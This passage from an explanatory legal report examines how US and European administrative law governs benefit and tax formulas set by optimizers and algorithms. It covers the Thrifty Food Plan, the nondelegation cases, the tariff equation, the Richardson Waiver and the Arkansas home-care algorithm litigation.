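USDA has since acted on much of the criticism. In 2022 outside researchers could reproduce the baskets only with unpublished material from the agency. USDA's web page *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021*, updated in January 2026, now provides the model's code, its input files and the detailed contents of each basket. People who cannot program can use a simpler tool, a calculator from Tufts University (2025). In its exercises, users remove meat, lactose or gluten and check whether a diet can still meet the limits on cost and nutrients.

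### Was the plan a rule?

USDA published the 2021 plan as a report on its website and did not send it to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit every new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast-track procedure to disapprove it. Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether the plan was a rule. In July 2022, GAO's lawyers concluded that it was, in a decision that appears in the Congressional Record under the misprinted title *Thrifty Flood Plan* (2022).

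The 1996 Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, with a few exceptions. GAO found that the plan met this definition because an agency had issued it, it governed future benefits, and it carried out a statute. None of the exceptions applied, because the plan covered an open class of families rather than named ones, concerned people outside the agency, and affected how much they would receive.

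USDA made four arguments against this:

- It relied on the benefits exemption and concluded that the plan was not a rule at all. GAO replied that the exemption lifts the duty of notice and comment but leaves the definition of a rule unchanged.
- Congress had not specifically ordered USDA to issue the plan as a rule or to submit it. GAO replied that the 1996 Act covers all rules, whether or not another statute mentions it.
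- Congress already had "constructive notice" that benefits would go up, meaning that it had enough information to be treated as knowing. GAO replied that only a formal report starts the review procedure, and that the Act has no exception for things Congress may already know.
- The pandemic gave USDA good cause to act quickly. GAO replied that good cause lets a rule take effect sooner but does not excuse the agency from submitting it. USDA had also failed to include the required finding of good cause in the plan, and had not made the plan effective immediately.

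GAO's reading of the exemption is persuasive, because a clause that exempts certain rules from a procedure would be unnecessary if they were not rules. But GAO is not a court, and its opinion did not stop the payments. GAO also did not decide whether USDA should have put the plan through notice and comment, though it noted that the SNAP statute requires USDA to use that procedure when it makes regulations for the program.

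### *Rodway* and the plan's predecessor

A federal appeals court had already faced a similar question about the Economy Food Plan, which USDA used in 1971 to set food stamp allotments at $108 a month for a family of four. Nine low-income households, New York City, Pennsylvania and a welfare rights organization sued, arguing that the diet was inadequate and that an allotment based on an average family left many others short. In *Rodway v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge J. Skelly Wright (1975) held the allotments invalid because USDA had issued them without notice, comments or a statement of reasons, a point the plaintiffs had not raised in the lower court. The benefits exemption did not apply because USDA had waived it in a regulation issued five days before the allotments.

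USDA pointed out that it had consulted the public on new food stamp regulations that same year. The court found that the notice for those regulations covered shops, banks and state agencies but not the allotments. USDA then argued that the public already knew about the Economy Food Plan from debates in Congress. The court answered that people should not have to search scattered federal publications to learn what an agency proposes. Finally, USDA offered sworn statements from two officials explaining the allotments. The court refused to rely on reasons written for the lawsuit, and added that such statements could not respond to public comments because USDA had never invited any.

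The court counted over ten million families who depended on food stamps, so it left the invalid allotments in force and gave USDA 120 days to redo the rulemaking properly. The order led to a real consultation. *Proposed USDA Food Stamp Cutbacks for the Elderly*, a 1975 hearing record of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, includes comments filed in the new rulemaking and a paper by Ronald Pollack, who had argued *Rodway* for the households, on the inadequacies of the Thrifty Food Plan. But the new plan cost the same as the old one, so winning on procedure did not bring the households a more generous diet.

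Wright also questioned the use of an average family. By USDA's figures for September 1971, the Economy Food Plan cost $109.70 a month for the model family, which had a child aged 6 to 9 and a boy aged 9 to 12. For a family with two boys aged 15 to 20 instead, it cost $132.80, yet both families received the same allotment. The court read the statute as requiring that virtually every household receive enough for an adequate diet. USDA could keep using an average only if it showed that the resulting allotments met this requirement. Otherwise it would have to tailor the allotments more closely or raise them for everyone.

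One of the three judges, Malcolm Wilkey, thought this part of the opinion was unnecessary to the decision and doubted that all of it was helpful. That part would also carry less weight today because the statute now specifies the family of four and calls for uniform allotments.

In a footnote that may matter more for optimizers, the court accepted that USDA need not consult the public each time it adjusts the allotments for food prices, if it finds good cause and the update is "purely a statistical calculation" that leaves the policy behind the allotments unchanged. The monthly price updates to the Thrifty Food Plan fit that description, but the 2021 rerun would be much harder to describe that way because USDA set new limits on eggs and chose a price cut-off.

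### Other ways to price a healthy diet

GAO's audit left open whether a different method would give a very different benefit. USDA commissioned the research firm Mathematica to find out. *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan* (Bardin, Kranker and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that an expert panel suggested, mostly using data from the same period as the 2021 plan.

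The panel's preferred method was to add up the food bills of real households that match the family of four in the statute and already buy healthy food. There were too few such households to give a reliable cost, as one of the two datasets covered just 4,826 households of all kinds.

A second method used an economic model of how people choose among foods, with limits on cost and nutrition. It put the family's daily cost at $27.66 in June 2021 prices, against $27.60 for the existing optimizer. The close match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the new model used similar data and dietary targets and would probably share any errors in them. A related model of the cheapest way to produce a diet of a given quality gave no meaningful results.

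The researchers also had nutritionists write healthy, lower-cost menus, then priced the menus at $44.73 a day, about 60% more than the official plan. The nutritionists apparently did not have a price for every ingredient as they worked, so they may have missed savings that an optimizer would find. But they were also planning whole meals, while the optimizer only chooses quantities of food, without checking whether they make a meal. Bardin and colleagues do not determine how much of the gap comes from each difference.

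This time there is a public record of outside comment. Mathematica's *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the TFP*, a separate document, gives the firm's responses to two sets of peer reviewers and its reasons for rejecting a few of their suggestions.

### Congress freezes the cost

USDA was due to re-evaluate the plan again by the end of 2026. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Food and Nutrition Service's Preparedness for the 2026 Thrifty Food Plan Change* (2025) reviews the agency's preparations. (USDA renamed the agency the Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026.) The agency had appointed a project manager and approved a project charter, and by March 2025 GAO had closed all eight of its recommendations. But in April 2025 the management plan was still a draft, and officials had changed the dates of more than ten milestones to "to be determined"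 while they waited for instructions from the new administration and for possible changes in the law.

In July 2025 Congress passed a budget act that abolished the five-year deadline for re-evaluating the plan and made re-evaluations optional, with none allowed before 1 October 2027. The act also bars any re-evaluation from raising the cost of the plan beyond inflation. The USDA Office of Inspector General made no recommendations because the deadline no longer existed.

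Bardin and colleagues point out that this changes the question USDA uses the model to answer. In 2021 USDA asked how little a healthy diet could cost. From 2027 it will have to ask whether a healthy diet can fit within the cost of the 2021 plan, adjusted for inflation. The ban covers only increases, so a re-evaluation could apparently still lower the benefit.

If new dietary guidance calls for more expensive food, officials will have to offset the added cost elsewhere in the basket. In the two-food example, if a law froze the benefit at $24, officials could not keep both the 12-portion minimum and the limit of 5 portions of beans. They would have to allow a sixth portion of beans or accept a diet of about 11⅓ portions.

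## Who may set the formula

When Congress limited the cost of the Thrifty Food Plan in 2025, it took over one setting of the model from USDA, which still chooses most of the others. Legislatures often divide the work this way, but the law limits how much of a formula they can leave to an agency, and how much the agency can leave to a contractor or a computer program.

In the US, this limit is called the nondelegation doctrine. The Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, so when Congress leaves a decision to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935.

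### A charge with no rate in the statute

The most relevant recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a charge on telephone companies. Congress requires them to pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services for low-income households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it did not set the amount. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, calculates a "contribution factor" every quarter:

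factor = projected cost of the programs ÷ projected revenue of the companies

Each company pays its projected revenue multiplied by the factor. At 25%, a company that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers.

The factor can rise when revenue falls, even if the programs cost the same. If they cost $2 billion a quarter, the factor is 25% when revenue is $8 billion and 37% when it is $5.4 billion. The actual factor rose from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, partly because spending grew and partly because the FCC counts only revenue from services such as long-distance calls, and that revenue has shrunk.

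Consumers' Research, a nonprofit organization, argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress must set either a rate or a maximum total for any tax. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, relied on cases from 1928 and 1989 in which the Court had refused to create a stricter delegation rule for taxes. She also pointed out that a numerical limit may be too high to restrain anyone. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could have let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, but could not have told it to collect only what a narrowly defined program needs.

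The statute requires contributions "sufficient" to support the programs, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. Kagan wrote that if you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, the friend has not followed your instructions. Congress also named the beneficiaries and restricted the subsidies to services that are affordable, that most households already buy, and that are essential to education, health or safety. Without such restrictions, the FCC could define the programs however it liked, and the maximum would mean little.

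In an optimization, "sufficient" would constrain the total but not how the cost is divided among companies. The FCC charges every company the same percentage, but an optimizer might find separate rates for large and small companies that raise the same sum. Whether the FCC could adopt them would depend on the statute's requirement that contributions be "equitable and nondiscriminatory", which the Court had no need to interpret.

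Congress could probably tell an agency to find the tax rates that raise just enough for a well-defined program, since that instruction would resemble the statute the Court upheld. Telling the agency to find the rates that maximize social welfare, with no further detail, would be much riskier. One of the statutes the Court struck down in 1935 also offered only general aims, such as expanding the economy. A revenue cap might not save such an instruction, given the majority's view of the $5 trillion example. The Court also expects Congress to give more guidance when it grants greater power, so a program that set the whole income tax would need more detailed instructions than one that set a telephone charge.

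### The contractor's role

The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit owned by an association of telephone companies, prepares the projections for the FCC. It adds up the companies' revenue forecasts and estimates what the programs will cost. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had unlawfully given the nonprofit the power to set the charge.

The Court compared two older cases about coal. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The telephone fund was closer to the 1940 scheme. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules for its estimates. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means. The FCC can revise the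 estimates before it publishes the factor and for 14 days afterward.

An agency could hire a vendor to run an optimizer on similar terms. The agency would choose the objective function and the constraints, and no result would take effect until the agency adopted it. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the vendor made policy choices. For example, USDA's price cut-off for "low-cost" foods had a large effect on the food benefit. A contractor who picked such a cut-off on its own would be making policy, even if the contract described the work as technical.

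A self-updating formula is a problem if its new numbers take effect without any decision by the agency. The FCC's factor also takes effect automatically after 14 days, but only because the FCC has already reviewed the estimates and published the result. An agency that runs the optimizer itself has not given power to a private party, so the coal cases do not apply directly. It would still have to show that Congress allowed it to commit in advance to whatever the program produces.

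The agency's approval can apparently be superficial. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates, but the Court held that the agency's consent is enough, "regardless of how freely given". An official who signed off on every result without understanding it might pass this test, although the agency would still have to give reasons for the formula. The Court did not decide whether the telephone statute itself allows the FCC to outsource the work, because the challengers had not raised the point. An agency that wants to use a vendor should therefore check whether its own statute allows it.

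### The case for a rate set by Congress

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, would have struck the charge down. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress, though he accepted that a cap on the total might sometimes be enough. Congress lets bank regulators set their own charges, but Gorsuch classed those charges as fees, which, unlike taxes, are limited by the cost of a service or of a burden the payer creates.

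The two sides also disagreed about whether "sufficient" had restrained the FCC in practice. Gorsuch calculated that spending had nearly doubled since 1998, after adjusting for inflation. The majority started from 1999 and found that contributions, also adjusted for inflation, had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion. Some of the programs had barely begun in 1998, so 1999 is a better starting point for judging whether the FCC kept expanding them. Gorsuch replied that a cap should have controlled the initial growth.

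His approach would still leave some room for an optimizer. In the 1928 case, Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on a chemical and let the President adjust it by up to 50% to offset differences in production costs. Gorsuch considered this acceptable because the rate could move only within fixed bounds and for a specified reason. Congress could similarly set a tax rate of 20% and let an agency's optimizer move it between 18% and 22% for a stated purpose. His objection concerns taxes, so it would not directly apply to benefit levels set by an agency.

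### The tariff equation

A published formula is no help if the government lacks the power to impose the charge at all. In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Office of the US Trade Representative published an equation for them, which can be rearranged so that a trade deficit gives a positive rate:

rate = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is US imports of goods from a country and x is US exports to it. ε measures how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and φ measures how much a tariff raises import prices. Officials set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. The Tax Foundation pointed out that these values multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports.

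In 2024 the US imported about $439 billion of goods from China and exported $144 billion to it. The deficit of $295 billion was 67% of imports. Trump set the tariff at roughly half that percentage, 34%. No country's rate was below 10%.

Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) got even this simple equation wrong by swapping the meanings of x and m. That would have put China's figure at over 200% before the halving. AEI, a Washington think tank, found a more serious problem in the equation itself. The value of φ should reflect how import prices respond to tariffs, but officials had based it on evidence about retail prices, which rise much less. AEI calculated that this inflated the results fourfold. Correcting it would reduce China's 67% to about 17%, half of which is below the 10% minimum.

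The equation estimates the tariff that would balance trade with one country. No optimizer produced it, and it does not compare tariffs to see which scores best. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which cites news reports, officials drafted several formulas and Trump chose this one.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three without discussing the equation. Trump had relied on a 1977 emergency powers statute that lets the President "regulate" imports. The Court held that regulating imports does not include taxing them. The statute lists nine kinds of action the President may take and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

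According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for unusually far-reaching action. The other three thought ordinary interpretation of the statute was enough.

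The tariffs lacked legal authority, so neither correcting φ nor using an optimizer to find a better formula would have saved them. Australia's Robodebt scheme also lacked legal authority, regardless of whether its arithmetic was right. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the telephone case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), had predicted that opponents of the tariffs might do better by disputing what Congress had authorized than by arguing that it had delegated too much.

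On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered an end to certain tariffs and imposed a temporary import surcharge under the Trade Act of 1974, according to a list kept by the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative. That act does mention duties, but it limits the surcharge to 15% and, unless Congress extends it, to 150 days. An optimizer used to set the surcharge would have to treat both limits as constraints.

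### When the statute is vague

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have preferred another. This rule came from *Chevron* (1984), which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is long-standing and consistent, but they don't have to follow it.

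Suppose Congress tells an agency to reduce a benefit "as earnings rise", and the optimizer's best schedule makes no reduction between $800 and $1,200 of earnings. The agency could once have argued that the phrase was unclear and that the agency's reading was reasonable. Now a judge would decide whether the statute allows a range with no reduction, however well the schedule scores.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies discretion, for example by using the word "appropriate". The court then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it in a reasoned way. If Congress had asked for an "appropriate" withdrawal rate, a judge would probably leave the choice between 55% and 58% to the agency, but might not accept 100%.

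In 1997 the FCC wrote that it must consider every criterion for subsidizing a service, but that a service need not meet them all. In the telephone case, the Supreme Court, citing *Loper Bright*, read the main criteria as separate requirements. The FCC won, but with less freedom than it had believed it had. This difference can matter a lot to an optimizer. An agency that can weigh criteria against one another can put them all into the objective function, where a good score on one can make up for a poor score on another. If a service must meet every criterion, each one becomes a constraint.

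### Does an optimizer bring its own principle?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits easily within US delegation law. A learning program cannot run until someone has stated its objective in precise mathematical terms, which would be clearer than many of the principles courts have accepted, such as regulating in the "public interest". They also argued that a program has no interests, unlike the coal producers in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), and that officials remain responsible for how they use it.

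Someone must state the objective that a formula is optimized for. Under delegation law, whether an agency may do so depends on whether Congress gave it enough guidance. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can cure an excessive delegation by adopting its own limits. An agency therefore cannot make up for a principle missing from the statute by writing a precise objective.

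Words such as "fair" leave a wide choice of objectives. Suppose an agency must divide $600 a month fairly among three families whose incomes are $100, $300 and $800 below the poverty line. These objectives all sound fair:

- To leave as few families as possible in poverty, the optimizer pays the first two families $100 and $300. Even if the third gets the remaining $200, it is still $600 short.
- To make the largest shortfall as small as possible, it pays the second family $50 and the third $550. Both are then $250 short, and the first family gets nothing. All three remain in poverty.
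- To minimize the total shortfall, it could choose either of these divisions, since both leave a total of $600.

"Adequate" is more definite, but it usually sets a minimum, so it works better as a constraint than as an objective. Many diets are adequate, so an optimizer needs another criterion to choose among them. For the food plan, USDA chose closeness to current diets.

A court might still uphold a statute that asks for an "adequate" benefit, because the constitutional test is lenient. Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion is therefore probably right for most benefit programs, but largely because Congress does not have to specify an objective function. The agency then chooses the objective and could change it after seeing who gains and who loses. To guard against this, the Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* recommends that agencies publicly state a tool's purpose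 and decision criteria before developing it.

### Where the legislature must decide more

The constitutions of Poland and Finland come closer to Gorsuch's view. Poland's requires a statute to set tax rates, and Finland's requires a statute to contain provisions on the amount of a state tax. In either country, parliament could enact rates found by an optimizer, but it could not simply leave the tax agency to choose them.

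From 2014, Polish job centres used software to score unemployed people's answers to 24 questions and assign each person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The statute left the details to a ministerial regulation. The human rights commissioner challenged this, and in June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parliament itself had to specify what personal data the profiling used. Poland abolished the system in 2019. The ruling concerned the legal source of the rules, not the accuracy of the scores, so parliament might have been able to enact much the same system by statute. But the requirement would make it difficult for a government to have an optimizer search through hundreds of personal facts, because parliament would have to list the types of data in advance.

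Under the German constitution, a statute that lets the government make regulations, such as those setting a formula's numbers, must specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. This is a more demanding standard than the US "intelligible principle". Separate rules govern how an agency applies a formula. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only if a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Most tax and social security cases fall under their own procedural codes, which allow full automation more broadly, provided that nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it.

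Finland's 2023 law on automated decisions restricts the technology further. An authority can automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. The software must follow processing rules that people have written in advance. According to the government's explanation of the bill, this excludes systems that learn decision rules from data, so an opaque model of this kind could not decide a Finnish claimant's benefit.

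The law would probably allow software to apply a published formula, even if machine learning helped find its numbers, as long as the formula had a proper legal basis. A self-updating formula would have to pause after each run so that officials could write the new numbers into the processing rules before the software used them.

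## When the public must be consulted

An agency with the power to set a formula may still have to consult the public first. For a US federal agency, this depends on whether the formula is a rule, whether an exemption applies, and whether another statute requires consultation anyway.

### Rules that exist only in code

A published formula is easy to classify as a rule because it applies to everyone from a future date and carries out a statute. GAO concluded for these reasons that the Thrifty Food Plan was a rule. Policy choices that appear only in software are harder to classify. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that programmers who write such software are making rules without the required procedure.

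Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which caseworkers use to decide claims for food stamps and for Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorized. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though caseworkers reviewed its results. In 2008 Colorado repaid USDA $9.4 million for food stamp errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

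Citron argues that an income limit applied to every future patient works as a rule, whatever officials intended. She relied on a 1994 case about a schedule of fines that the FCC had issued only as policy guidance. The court treated the schedule as a binding rule that needed notice and comment, because the FCC had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. Software is more consistent than the FCC was, since it applies its limits in every case.

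But the FCC wrote its schedule on purpose, and the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule includes the words "designed to". A judge could reasonably hold that a programming error isn't designed to do anything. Consultation also wouldn't have made the limits for cancer patients lawful. Citron's argument is stronger where the law leaves a choice open and a programmer makes it, for example by choosing which month's earnings to count.

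An opaque model may contain thousands of such choices. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If no official has written those rules down, the agency has nothing specific to consult the public about.

Agencies can also avoid notice and comment by calling a rule "interpretive", meaning that it only explains what the law already requires. This rarely works for rules that set a specific number. In *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996), USDA had required an eight-foot fence around dangerous animals and said it was interpreting a regulation that called for sound enclosures. A federal appeals court answered that nobody could derive eight feet from those words by interpretation. An optimizer's withdrawal rate of 58% would have the same problem if the statute asked only for an "appropriate"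 rate.

### The benefits exemption and the Richardson Waiver

Most benefit formulas are therefore rules, but they fall squarely within the benefits exemption, which also covers grants, loans and contracts.

For half a century the exemption mattered less than its text suggests, because several agencies had promised not to use it. The best known of these promises is the Richardson Waiver of 1971, named after Elliot Richardson, then head of the federal health and welfare department. Under it, the department committed to notice and comment for rules on grants and benefits, and officials were to use the good-cause exception "sparingly". In 1982 the department proposed a regulation confirming the policy but never adopted it, so a later secretary could drop the policy by publishing a short notice.

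Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew the waiver under which the Department of Health and Human Services had consulted the public on benefit rules. He did so with immediate effect on 3 March 2025, in the department's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). He argued that the waiver contradicted the Act. This is unconvincing, because the Act allows agencies to skip consultation on benefits but does not forbid them to consult, and the notice itself leaves them free to do so. The notice cites *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court barred courts from demanding extra procedure but left agencies free to offer it. Kennedy's other reason, that consultation costs money and slows the department down, is a policy judgment that a secretary is entitled to make.

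In 2008 Citron listed Medicaid among the programs to which the exemption no longer applied, and cited a court decision that the waiver would last until the department ended it. The department has since ended the waiver and can now issue federal Medicaid rules without public comment, unless another law requires it.

Other agencies have also ended their waivers. *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures* (Tompkins, Freund and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Small Business Administration ended its 1974 waiver on 31 August 2026. The agency expects to save $32,340 a year. It did not consult anyone about the change, on the ground that it concerned only the agency's own procedure. The Department of Labor dropped its waiver in 2025.

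USDA gave up its waiver in 2013, after taking comments for 30 days. The decision in *Rodway* depended on that waiver, so claimants today would have to rely on the food benefit statute instead.

In *Smart Approaches to Marijuana v. Kennedy* (May 2026), a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the end of the Richardson Waiver because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The judge added that an agency does not expand its duties under a statute by choosing to do more than the statute requires. The remark was not needed to decide the case, but other courts are unlikely to disagree with it.

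An agency would not have to stretch the exemption to cover a benefit formula. Agencies that do stretch it may have more trouble. In December 2025 the Department of Justice used it to rewrite civil rights regulations without public comment, on the grounds that those regulations apply to organizations that receive federal grants. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes this as arguably outside the exemption. It also describes a 2026 ruling in which a court read two other exceptions narrowly and struck down most of a rule on immigration appeals.

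### How often agencies skip consultation

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, most of which had an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies issued 128 of these, or 11%, without first publishing a proposal for comment. Twelve were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless someone objects. The other 116 were interim final rules, which generally take effect at once and are open to comment afterward.

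Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 rules, saying that prior consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They cited the benefits exemption for only 11. The waivers probably kept that number down, and GAO's count ends six weeks before the health department dropped its waiver. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of final rules from the first six months of the second Trump administration skipped notice and comment. That count includes minor rules, so it can't be compared directly with GAO's 11%.

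Agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim final rules after issuing them. People whose benefits have already changed may find this a poor substitute for commenting beforehand. According to a study that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, agencies never finalized about 60% of the interim final rules issued since the early 1990s.

### Statutes that require consultation anyway

By its own terms, the policy in the 2025 notice does not apply where another law requires public comment. The food benefit statute is one such law, but USDA could argue that a new Thrifty Food Plan is a report, not a regulation covered by the statute.

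The Social Security Act has a similar provision. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the Social Security Administration said it follows the ordinary rulemaking procedures because of the act. It skipped public comment on that rule, which deleted provisions on drug addiction that Congress had overridden in 1996. The agency said comment was "unnecessary" because nothing would change in practice. It could not give that reason for a new benefit formula, which would change practice.

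When a statute requires a benefits program to follow the rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency has only a weak argument that the section's exemption for benefits still applies. The exemption is in the same section as the procedures, but applying it would leave the statute's requirement with almost no effect, because the program exists to pay benefits.

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, has its own, stricter rule. Since 1987 its statute has required notice and comment for any rule, requirement or statement of policy that "establishes or changes a substantive legal standard" on payment. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to a formula in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019). SCOTUSblog's *Notice and comment under the Medicare Act* explains the case.

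Medicare pays more to hospitals that treat many poor patients. Part of the calculation is roughly the share of a hospital's Medicare patient days that belong to people on a federal low-income benefit. The health department decided to include patients in Medicare Part C, the version run by private insurers, whose members tend to be better off. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 Medicare patient days, 200 of them for low-income patients, for a share of 20%. Adding 500 Part C days, 50 of them for low-income patients, lowers the share to 250 out of 1,500, or 16.7%. The hospital would be paid based on the lower figure even though its patients had not changed.

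A court had struck down an earlier regulation that included Part C patients in hospitals' fractions. The department then posted a spreadsheet online with the 2012 fractions for 3,500 hospitals and a note that they included Part C patients. The government estimated that more than $3 billion depended on whether those patients were included.

The hospitals won by seven votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the choice was plainly substantive because it affected a hospital's right to payment. Calling it an interpretation did not exempt the department from seeking public comment, since Congress had copied the good-cause exception into the Medicare statute but not the exception for interpretive rules. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, feared that requiring public comment on much of Medicare's vast set of manuals could become "a major roadblock" to running the program. He also complained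 that the majority had not explained how to recognize a "substantive legal standard", and the Court did leave that largely open.

The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the appeals court had found every element of the provision "readily met". New hospital payment weights found by an optimizer would also meet every element, whether the department issued the weights as a regulation, a manual or a spreadsheet.

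### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

States have their own administrative procedure acts, and a court applied one of them in the leading American case on a benefit algorithm. The formula in that case sorted people into groups and was not produced by optimization, but a state that adopted an optimized formula in the same way would have broken the same law.

Arkansas runs a Medicaid program called ARChoices, which pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). For about 17 years, nurses used their own judgment to set each person's hours, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal database Midpage. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgment with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. It used answers to a questionnaire to assign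 each person to a group with a fixed number of hours, which nurses could no longer increase.

Seven people with severe disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size reduces 56 hours to about 32. Midpage lists the results, including going without food, lying in soiled clothing, missing treatments and a higher risk of falls.

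Accounts of the wider effect differ. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most recipients had gone from about eight hours of care a day to about five. Calo and Citron (2020) write in *The Automated Administrative State* that the change harmed nearly half of recipients. They also report that the system reduced one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems".

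The department had held a limited consultation in late 2015, when it published rules to renew two home-care programs and merge them into ARChoices. According to the plaintiffs, the notice did not mention the new way of setting hours. The department argued that it had substantially complied with the state's notice requirements and that recipients knew about the algorithm anyway. USDA had raised much the same defense in *Rodway*.

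In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. The court found that the plaintiffs would probably win their notice claim and that money could not repair the harm. It also held that they did not have to use the department's own appeals first, which would have dealt with each person's hours and left the algorithm in place. Because the ruling concerned a temporary order, the court did not finally decide whether the notice was unlawful.

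On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. That same week the department brought the algorithm back as an emergency rule, which needs no public notice and can last up to 120 days. Griffen suspended the emergency rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Federal officials had meanwhile ruled out a return to the nurses' discretion, and the department built up a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 yearly assessments.

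In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By then the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted his ban, so the court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The plaintiffs had protected their hours for a time and forced the department to make its rule publicly. But Griffen's ruling was about notice, so it could not guarantee anyone's hours once the department had followed the procedure.

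### Tax rules

The benefits exemption does not cover taxes, so the Treasury and the IRS must use notice and comment unless a rule is interpretive or they have good cause. The Treasury long regarded most of its tax regulations as interpretive, though it usually invited comments on them anyway. The IRS also issues shorter notices, often without inviting comments first, and courts have tended to rule against them.

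The turning point was *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022). A 2007 IRS notice required taxpayers to report certain employee benefit plans built around life insurance. A Michigan company and its two owners did not report theirs and had to pay penalties. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set the notice aside because the IRS had not consulted the public before issuing it. Consultation was required because the notice created a new duty, backed by penalties, rather than just interpreting the law, and Congress had not expressly excused the IRS from consulting.

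Later the same year, the US Tax Court reached the same result in *Green Valley Investors v. Commissioner*, which concerned a notice about tax shelters that use conservation easements. The Eleventh Circuit agreed about that notice in *Green Rock v. IRS* (2024), and the Treasury replaced the notice with a regulation after taking comments. In *Liberty Global v. United States* (2022), a federal court in Colorado struck down a temporary regulation that the Treasury had issued without prior comment to close a gap in the 2017 tax law. The judge did not accept that the Treasury had good cause to skip comment.

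The yearly bracket thresholds are safe from this kind of challenge because the IRS has no discretion in setting them. But if Congress let the Treasury choose the rate at which a tax credit shrinks as income rises, and the IRS announced an optimized rate in a notice, the notice would change what taxpayers owe. A court would therefore probably set it aside under *Mann*.

### When a new run is a new rule

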